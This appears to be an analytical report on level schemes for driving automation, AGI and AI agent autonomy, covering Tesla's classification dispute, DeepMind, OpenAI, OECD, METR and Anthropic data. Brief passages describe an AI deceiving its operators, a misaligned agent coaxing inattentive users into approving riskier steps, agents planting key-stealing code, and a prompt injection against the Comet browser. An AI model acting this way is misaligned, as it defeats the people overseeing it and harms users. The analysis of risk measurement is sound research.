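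A later survey by the market-research company J.D. Power, with partners including researchers at MIT, shows that experts can struggle with the levels too. Respondents chose among seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle", and those who thought they knew more about the subject scored worse. Koopman argues in Streetsblog's *We’re Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* that the question made no sense. J3016 rejects the term "self-driving" because people use it for anything from Level 1 to Level 5. One of the answers counted as correct described Level 4, which J3016 says nobody should call "fully automated". Koopman doubts that the average consumer can understand these terms if specialists in surveys, technology and consumer education got them wrong.

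These surveys measured how well people understood definitions, names and capabilities. None tested whether describing the same car as Level 4 instead of Level 2 changed how dangerous people thought it was. They support the claim that people misunderstand what they must do at each level, but not the claim that people think a higher level is more dangerous. The AAA result suggests that drivers are more likely to make the opposite mistake and assume that more automation means they can relax.

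### Tesla's Level 2 classification in California

California's rules for autonomous vehicles apply to Levels 3, 4 and 5, and the DMV does not regulate Level 2 systems, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. The difference affects what the public can learn, because a company whose cars count as autonomous must disclose all their crashes on public roads, even those that happen under manual control, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). The state publishes these reports, along with data on how often the automated systems disengage.

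In 2020 Tesla began letting selected customers try City Streets, a feature of the package it sold as "Full Self-Driving". The feature could follow city streets, respond to signs and signals, and take people to a destination with little intervention. In a letter to the DMV of 20 November, which Guidehouse Insights quotes, a Tesla lawyer wrote that City Streets "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". He cited the feature's limited ability to detect and respond to events. The Deep Dive reports that Tesla wrote in a second letter, in December, that it did not expect this to change much, so the final release would also be at Level 2.

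The DMV watched demonstrations and consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, before agreeing with Tesla that the system was at Level 2, according to TechYes' *Tesla FSD beta California DMV autonomous vehicle letter*. In a demonstration in November 2020, the DMV found that the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own".

Under this reasoning, a system that cannot yet drive safely is, oddly, exempt from the reports the public could use to learn how often it goes wrong. The exemption is based on the assumption that a human driver will catch the system's mistakes, but the drivers in this case were customers.

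Smith argued in 2021 that the DMV had drawn the line in the wrong place. He agreed that Tesla's system functioned as driver assistance, but thought its name and "beta" label showed that Tesla was developing an automated driving system and testing it on public roads. Companies use human drivers when they test automated vehicles because the vehicles are not ready, so a law on such tests would cover almost nothing if having a driver exempted them. Koopman calls this exemption the "level two loophole". Newer editions of J3016 support Smith's view, stating that it is "incorrect to classify" an automated feature as driver assistance simply because road tests require a supervising driver. The edition that California's regulations cited at the time lacked this passage.

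Tesla argued that it did not intend the feature to take over the whole driving task, and under J3016 the maker's design intent determines its level. But from May 2021 Tesla's marketing described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The classification therefore depended on whether Tesla's letters to the regulator or its advertisements to customers described the design correctly.

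The DMV reconsidered its approach in January 2022, and in April 2025 it proposed new definitions that address both parts of the problem. The definition of an autonomous vehicle would include vehicles "designed with the goal of" operating without human control or monitoring, and the DMV could use any relevant information to decide whether a feature meets the definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. A company's advertisements could then count as evidence against its own classification.

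### The case over the name Autopilot

California's DMV also filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and for telling customers that the driver does not need to take any action. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla also claimed a constitutional right to free speech.

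An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge, who placed Tesla's choice of names in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot or have its dealer licence suspended.

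Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). By then Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling. In its complaint, dated 13 February, Tesla says the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

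The case fits the IIHS finding that the name "Autopilot" misled people more than other names for systems at the same level. The case changed Tesla's advertising, but it did not change any feature's level, so it did not create any duty to report crashes.

China has tried to improve the names of the levels. Its voluntary national standard, which was due to take effect in March 2022, calls Level 2 "combined driver assistance" instead of SAE's "partial driving automation". It groups Levels 1 and 2 as driver assistance and reserves "automated driving" for Levels 3 to 5 (天天值得买, 2026, *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?*). Some people in the industry expected the standard to have little effect on advertising, because Chinese companies were used to SAE's terms.

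### The defence of the standard, and "driving" or "riding"

Wendling defends J3016 as an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public". Engineers need precise terms, and she says the definitions are consistent for anyone who takes the time to read them. She admits that the levels are a convention that could have been different, but says that without them people could not even have these arguments. Her defence is persuasive for engineers, but less so for everyone else. SAE International's own slides from 2017 listed customer education and training among the uses of the levels.

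SAE has also published a simplified chart for the public. Wendling concedes that the committee never found a correct way to draw how drivers or systems notice events and respond to them. Drivers most need to understand this part of driving because it separates Level 2 from Level 3.

Still, the levels do show who is supposed to be watching the road, which is important for safety. Seppelt and colleagues suggest asking consumers only about this, and replacing the six levels with two categories, "driving" and "riding". Consumer Reports similarly thinks people need to know only whether they are the driver or a passenger. Koopman would also sort features by the user's responsibilities, but into more than two categories, and he thinks any successful scheme must be clear from a single picture.

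Using only two categories, driving and riding, would remove the temptation to treat Level 2++ as nearly Level 3, because a person who has to supervise the car is driving, however good the car is. The two categories would be no better than the present levels at showing how often a feature crashes. Level 3 is also hard to fit into either category. Someone using a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam is riding until the car signals them to take over, and has to be driving again a few seconds later. The scheme that Seppelt and colleagues tested had no real equivalent of Level 3 and used a test vehicle with a professional supervisor in its place.

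## Levels of general intelligence from DeepMind, OpenAI and the OECD

The driving levels also inspired a scale for AI in general. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proposed levels leading up to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they describe as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Their paper, *Position*, first appeared in 2023 and is usually known as "Levels of AGI". They argued that J3016 had allowed clear discussion of policy and progress on self-driving cars, and that AI as a whole needed something similar. They also hoped their levels would help people assess risks.

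### DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues grade systems on two dimensions. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it does that well. From Level 2 up, performance is a percentile among adults with the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

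| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None yet |
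| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

Deep Blue, Hintze's example of the lowest of the four types of AI, is near the top of the narrow column here because the grid measures results, regardless of how a system gets them. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were competent at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues put them at Level 1.

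These placements are approximate because the researchers did not propose the standard set of tasks that a firm classification would need, and they left open what share of the tasks a system would have to pass. They also chose to rate what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The levels therefore leave out exposure, and a model kept in a laboratory has the same level as an identical one with a billion users.

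The grid does show how widely the meanings of "AGI" differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues match this view to Level 1. They match the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to Level 4. Someone who announces AGI could therefore mean anything from Level 1 to Level 4.

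Morris and colleagues expected the kind of danger to change with each level. Below Expert AGI, most risks would come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. Expert AGI would bring job losses and economic disruption. The most extreme risks would probably emerge at the top two levels, where a system might deceive its operators to achieve a goal they had specified badly. But some risks would shrink at higher levels. Expert AGI, for instance, would probably botch fewer tasks than the systems below it.

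A separate table in the paper grades autonomy, from people doing everything themselves to an AI acting on its own, and gives example risks for each step. People who use AI as a tool may lose skills, and those who consult it may trust it too much. People who treat it as a collaborator may form one-sided relationships with it. An AI that leads the work while people assist could displace workers on a large scale, and a fully autonomous one could pursue goals its developers did not intend. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. Morris and colleagues therefore argue that risk is better judged by capability and autonomy together than by capability alone, which is all the AGI level measures.

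### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI presented its own ladder to employees at a staff meeting on 9 July 2024. It became public two days later through Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving*. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages, and the business news site PYMNTS gives fuller descriptions of some of them:

1. **Chatbots** can hold a conversation.
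2. **Reasoners** can solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
3. **Agents** can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. **Innovators** can help with invention.
5. **Organizations** can do the work of an entire organization.

OpenAI rated itself and believed it was at the first level, approaching the second. Later that month it posted that the levels were "a work in progress" and that it would share more soon, according to Fanatical Futurist (2024).

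Bloomberg described the stages as an effort to help people understand OpenAI's thinking about safety, but none of them mentions harm. The stages also measure different things. Chatbots, reasoners and innovators differ in intellectual ability, agents in how long they can act alone, and organizations in the scale of their work. A crude program that acts for days without reasoning well would fit the third stage but not the second. A higher stage can also be less dangerous, since a reasoner with expert knowledge of viruses might be far more useful to a terrorist than an agent that spends days booking business trips. DeepMind avoids this problem by grading autonomy separately. Fortune (2024) observed that the five tiers might make OpenAI's progress look systematic and driven by metrics, and saw a problem with the term AGI itself.

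OpenAI has since made a larger claim without assigning the model a stage. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reporters asked its president, Greg Brockman, whether the model could herald AGI. He replied, "I think it might be about this model," according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Because "AGI" can refer to any of four levels in DeepMind's grid, it is hard to say what evidence would prove him wrong.

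### The OECD's capability indicators

The OECD uses nine scales instead of one. OECD staff and outside experts spent five years developing them to help policymakers compare AI with human abilities. The scales cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; critical thinking and metacognition; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels. According to the OECD, Level 1 covers abilities that AI has long had, and a system at Level 5 can replicate every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, a system must consistently and reliably have most aspects of the capability described there.

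The OECD rates the state of the art in each area, using systems that range from language models to robots. The ratings for language and manipulation may therefore describe different systems, and no individual product gets an overall level. A labour ministry can use the ratings to see which kinds of work AI can do, but they don't help a safety regulator decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

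The OECD now uses the scales for the first of these purposes. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes the OECD's AI Exposure Measure, which compares the nine capabilities with what different occupations require. The OECD intends it to support policy on work, skills and education. "Exposure" here means how closely AI's abilities match the needs of a job, and the measure does not cover how many people or systems a model can harm.

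### More danger at the same level

An overall level hides differences between abilities, so a model can become much more dangerous without moving up. For example, suppose an assessor applies DeepMind's levels using 100 tasks, one of which is breaking into well-defended computers. Morris and colleagues mention a 90% pass mark as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set. With that pass mark, a general system reaches Level 2 when it matches the median skilled adult on at least 90 tasks. A hypothetical model starts with 85 passes, and its developer tries two different updates.

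| Version of the invented model | Tasks passed at Level 2 | Overall level | Percentile at breaking into computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 1 | 40th |
| With security training | 86 | 1 | 99th |
| With training in poetry, translation and three other harmless tasks | 90 | 2 | 40th |

The security training takes the model from mediocre at hacking to better than almost every human specialist, but it adds only one pass, so the model stays at Level 1. The other version is no better at hacking than the original but reaches Level 2. If the two versions have the same users, tools and safeguards, and the five new skills are harmless, the Level 1 version is more dangerous, which breaks the tracking condition.

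Morris and colleagues were aware of this problem and warned that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety, for example if it learns a lot of chemical engineering before it learns sound ethical reasoning. They recommended that developers publish the mixture of levels behind a model's overall rating. They also leaned towards testing for dangerous abilities, though they worried that bad actors could use a public test to train models in them. These suggestions would make the reports more useful to safety assessors, but the overall level would still leave out the detail.

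A general label can leave out a specific danger. When GPT-6 Astra was released, someone who heard only that the "AGI era" had begun would not have learned about the model's cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disclosed that week that the model had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity on the company's separate danger ratings. International Business Times reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

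Astra is also evidence in favor of general levels. Brockman called the model a "generational leap", so general ability and one dangerous ability rose together. If they usually do, a general level is a reasonable first warning, though it cannot identify the danger. The invented example shows that one can rise without the other, but not how often this will happen.

### Why human skill is a poor measure of harm

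Even if a model were equally good at everything, its percentile would not show how much harm it could do. Matching the median adult at writing short essays and matching the median specialist in nerve agents both count as Competent, but the first is harmless and the second could be catastrophic if the model helps anyone who asks. In DeepMind's column for narrow AI, the chess program Stockfish is Superhuman, three levels above a program that matched the median professional hacker.

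A model's percentile rank against individual people also stays the same however many copies of it are running. A competent human hacker can attack only so many targets in a day, while a developer or thief with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a competent model at once.

Level 5 is the top of DeepMind's scale, so it covers both a system slightly better than the best human at everything and one that is vastly better. If superintelligent systems become harder to control as they improve, DeepMind's levels will not show it, because all of these systems will be at Level 5.

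### Old ratings

The ratings also go out of date quickly. The current version of "Levels of AGI", dated September 2025, renames Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". But it still describes the language models of September 2023 as the frontier and lists every level of general AI above the first as "not yet achieved".

The OECD (2025) finalised its ratings in November 2024 and published them the next year, so they are now two years old. It calls the indicators a beta version and has asked outside experts to help improve them. *From PISA to AI* sets out the OECD's longer-term plan for a regular set of tests, which it compares to PISA, the OECD's international tests of school pupils. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical report behind the scales and another 25 reviewed it. A method that needs so many people is unlikely to keep up with companies that release several models a year.

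Old ratings tend to place AI products too low, because the underlying models usually improve. Someone who consults the "Levels of AGI" table in late 2026 will find ChatGPT at Level 1, with no sign that it now runs on far more capable models.

### Capability profiles

One way to avoid averaging is to publish a score for each ability, which together make up a *capability profile*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely tested model of human abilities, to divide intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests that psychologists give to people and found that AI systems had very uneven profiles. The systems did well in areas that depend on knowledge and badly in others, above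 all in storing long-term memories.

The paper also reports a single AGI score for each model, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, which again averages across domains. If the ten domains count equally, a model could score 57% by getting 57% in every domain, or by getting full marks in five, 70% in a sixth and nothing in the other four. Weaknesses that lower the score don't necessarily make a model safer. A model that forgets everything between sessions could still break into a hospital's network in a single session. Both scores are for older models, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

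DeepMind has also moved towards profiles. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) builds on the original levels with a framework of ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

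Under their procedure, assessors first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developer has not seen. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile shows what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. A system might beat the median person on all ten faculties, or fall below the median on one or two and so struggle with some real work.

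The 2023 levels compared a system with adults who had the relevant skill, while the new profiles compare it with adults in general, which could confuse anyone who reads both papers. A model that knows more chemistry than 95% of the public may know less than most chemists, so it would look expert on the new measure but fall short of competent on the old one.

Burnell and colleagues score only imaginary systems, to illustrate their method. They say that good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many existing tests are public, so models may have seen the answers. They also want assessors to test whole systems, including built-in tools. This would help a profile reflect part of a system's exposure, but it would make it harder to tell what the model itself can do. For example, a model that can search the web may pass a history test by looking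 up the answers.

Profiles solve only part of the problem, because each faculty's score is an average across tasks. Suppose a profile covers ten faculties with 20 equally weighted tasks each, and one task is breaking into computers. A model that goes from zero to full marks on that task gains five points in one faculty and half a point in the overall average. The five-point rise is easier to notice, but an assessor would still need to know which task caused it. Hacking is not one of the ten faculties, and a profile meant to warn of danger needs a separate score for each dangerous capability.

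The profiles also omit propensity. Burnell and colleagues say that a system's willingness to take risks and how well its values match human ones will significantly affect its safety, but they leave a full account of these to other work. They advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual job. Their profiles could greatly improve the measurement of general intelligence without settling whether a system is safe to release.

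### OpenAI's proposal to measure intelligence with one number

While DeepMind has moved from one level to ten scores, OpenAI has proposed a single number. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. For a text of N words, or pieces of words, perplexity is:

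perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th word before seeing it. If a model gave every word that appeared a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A better model that gave each one a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

Pachocki has a serious argument for relying on one measure. He thinks most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of data. If so, a model that gets better at prediction should improve at many tasks at once, and one number could track much of its progress.

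On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI wants AI developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This would define a level by human control instead of human percentiles, and the thresholds could extend beyond DeepMind's highest level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

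In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes perplexity as a good candidate for one measure of progress. He quotes a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models. The researcher doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but prefers it to computing power alone, partly because developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing.

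OpenAI's measure also applies to the *base model*, the version before the developer trains it further for particular uses. A developer could teach a base model to hack, or connect it to new tools, without changing its perplexity score. If the security training in the invented example above came at this later stage, perplexity would not reflect it, just as the overall level did not.

### The AGI clause

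For several years, billions of dollars could have depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the original terms excluded AGI and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had achieved it. This may have given OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it.

The companies also defined AGI by a profit threshold of $100 billion, according to a 2024 report by the technology publication The Information, cited in The Washington Times (2025). The definition was reportedly part of a 2023 agreement whose terms were not public. By June 2025 OpenAI's annualized revenue was $10 billion, so it was far below the threshold.

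Profit is an even worse guide to danger than a percentile. A company could earn $100 billion from a harmless chatbot but would earn nothing from an unreleased model that could disable a power grid. The definition suited its purpose of dividing money between two companies. But researchers and politicians also use the term "AGI" when they discuss extreme risks, so people could easily have mistaken a declaration of AGI under the contract for a safety warning or a scientific finding.

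The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025 to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This reduced the problem of self-classification, but the panel would still have had to decide what counted as AGI.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft went further and removed the clause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI (2026) says Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Brockman suggested less than five months later that AGI might have arrived, but this no longer affected the payments.

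## Autonomy levels for AI agents

Autonomy levels rate how much a system does without a person, whereas DeepMind's AGI levels rate what it can do. Engineers were grading machines by autonomy long before AI agents existed. The best-known early scale is in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles remotely.

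Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, give a version of the ten-level scale. At Level 1 the person does everything, and at Level 2 the computer offers a full set of options. At Level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at Level 6 the person has only a limited time to veto it. At Level 10 the computer ignores the person. The paper also splits automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One machine can have a different level for each function.

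*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended giving up on such levels. It reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and called the levels "counter-productive" because they drew attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator. The levels also implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when it can be at several at once. For example, a drone may navigate by itself while a person decides where to point its cameras. Developers who used the levels as a roadmap had automated particular functions without making the whole system more resilient.

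The board thought the military used too little autonomy. It wanted designers to list the mental tasks in a mission and decide, for each phase, whether the person or the computer would do them.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each level after the role left for the user.

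| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked | Plans the work and approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Gives feedback and pauses the agent, but may be unable to take over |
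| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential step | Supplies passwords and approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone throughout | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

The paper illustrates the levels with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A Level 1 agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and a Level 5 agent delivers a finished report. The model, tools and computer are the same in both cases. A developer can therefore keep a very capable agent at Level 1, or run a mediocre one at Level 5 on a simple task.

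Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from *agency*, an agent's capacity to act on its intentions, and an agent's tools can limit its agency. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The level measures only autonomy, so it leaves out much of an agent's exposure.

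### Other ways to grade an agent

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) grade agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. They argue that risk to people grows as users give up control, so developers should build semi-autonomous systems rather than fully autonomous ones.

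The same product can rank high on one scale and low on the other. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs is near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but it is at Level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale if a programmer plans the work and approves every command.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives each agent a profile instead of a single level. The profile has four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of roles and tasks it can handle). It can distinguish an agent that runs unsupervised in a simulation from one that runs unsupervised in a chemical plant, because the second has much greater efficacy.

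Levels on different scales are also hard to match. At Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate level of autonomy, a system does most tasks itself but depends on a person for critical decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, matches this to Level 2 on Feng's scale, but the description would fit Level 3 or 4 about as well.

### One coding agent, four uses

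Suppose a company uses the same coding agent in four ways. Each week the agent mistakenly attempts two destructive actions, such as deleting a table of data it should have kept. The expected damage is the number of mistakes, times the share that nobody catches, times the damage each one does. The figures are invented.

| Use of the same agent | Feng's level | Share of mistakes the user catches | Cost of each mistake | Expected cost per week |
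|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy, user approves every action with care | 1 | 90% | $100 | $20 |
| Test copy, approvals switched off | 4 | None | $100 | $200 |
| Live customer database, approvals switched off | 4 | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Live customer database, user approves every action by reflex | 1 | 5% | $50,000 | $95,000 |

The uses with approvals switched off are at Level 4 rather than Level 5 because the agent still stops when it needs a password. The agent is the same in every use, so the company sets the level when it decides how to use the agent.

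Switching off careful approvals makes the agent ten times as costly on the test copy. Connecting it to the live database then multiplies the cost by 500 without changing its level. The last use breaks the tracking condition because it is at Level 1 but costs 475 times as much as the Level 4 use on the test copy.

In that last use, approval has become a formality, which Feng and colleagues call "rubber stamping." They list it among the unsolved problems of Level 4, but it can happen wherever people approve a long series of mostly harmless actions. They also worry that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier steps. The level stays the same because it describes the role the developer designed for the user, much as a Level 2 car is still Level 2 when its driver falls asleep.

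Autonomy levels can also differ little in practice when users approve actions without paying attention. Some companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that a Level 5 agent might meet this criterion while a Level 4 agent doesn't, only because the Level 4 agent has to wait for a user's approval. If users always approve, the two agents are about equally risky.

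### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on how people use agents. It examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approvals off completely about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

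Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The figures don't show how carefully users who still approve each step read what they approve.

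The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is partly a choice.

For a wider view, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. Its model Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Some groups had high scores on one scale and low scores on the other:

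| Kind of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Routine checks on a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Anthropic chose these examples for their extreme scores, so they don't show how closely autonomy and risk are related overall. It also believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests. Even so, an agent that moves sodium on explicit instructions got a much higher risk score than one that checks servers on its own initiative, although the server-checking agent would have the higher autonomy level.

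Most of the activity looked fairly safe. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of actions, but that figure is probably too high because Claude tended to label actions as involving a person when none was involved. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as finding unknown security flaws. There was less human oversight of some of the work where a mistake could matter most.

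### Levels of products on the market

Staufer and colleagues applied Feng's levels to real products, relying on public information rather than testing the agents. Ordinary chat assistants were mostly at Levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser were at Levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at Levels 1 and 2 while a customer designed an agent with AI help. But the finished agent often ran at Levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email.

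A single product, such as ChatGPT Agent, could span most of the scale, from answering questions at Level 1 to acting on websites at Level 4. Because it did all this in the same chat window, users might not realise that a request would have real consequences. The Defense Science Board had made a similar complaint about drones.

Two of the products have similar autonomy levels but pose different risks. HubSpot's Breeze agents can run at Level 5, but they work mainly inside a company's own databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do outside. Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser at Levels 4 and 5, reads web pages that anyone can write. In 2025 security researchers found that text hidden in a web page could make Comet carry out an attacker's commands, a technique known as *prompt injection*.

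Feng and colleagues assume that even a Level 5 agent has an emergency off-switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, including Breeze. They also looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Anyone judging how dangerous these agents were would often have had little information besides the level.

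### Time horizons

The evaluation group METR measures how much an agent can finish alone on a continuous scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

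Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%. If *b* were 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task.

Time horizons have grown fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

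The trend is more certain than the individual figures. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon reported as 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

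Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same amount is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

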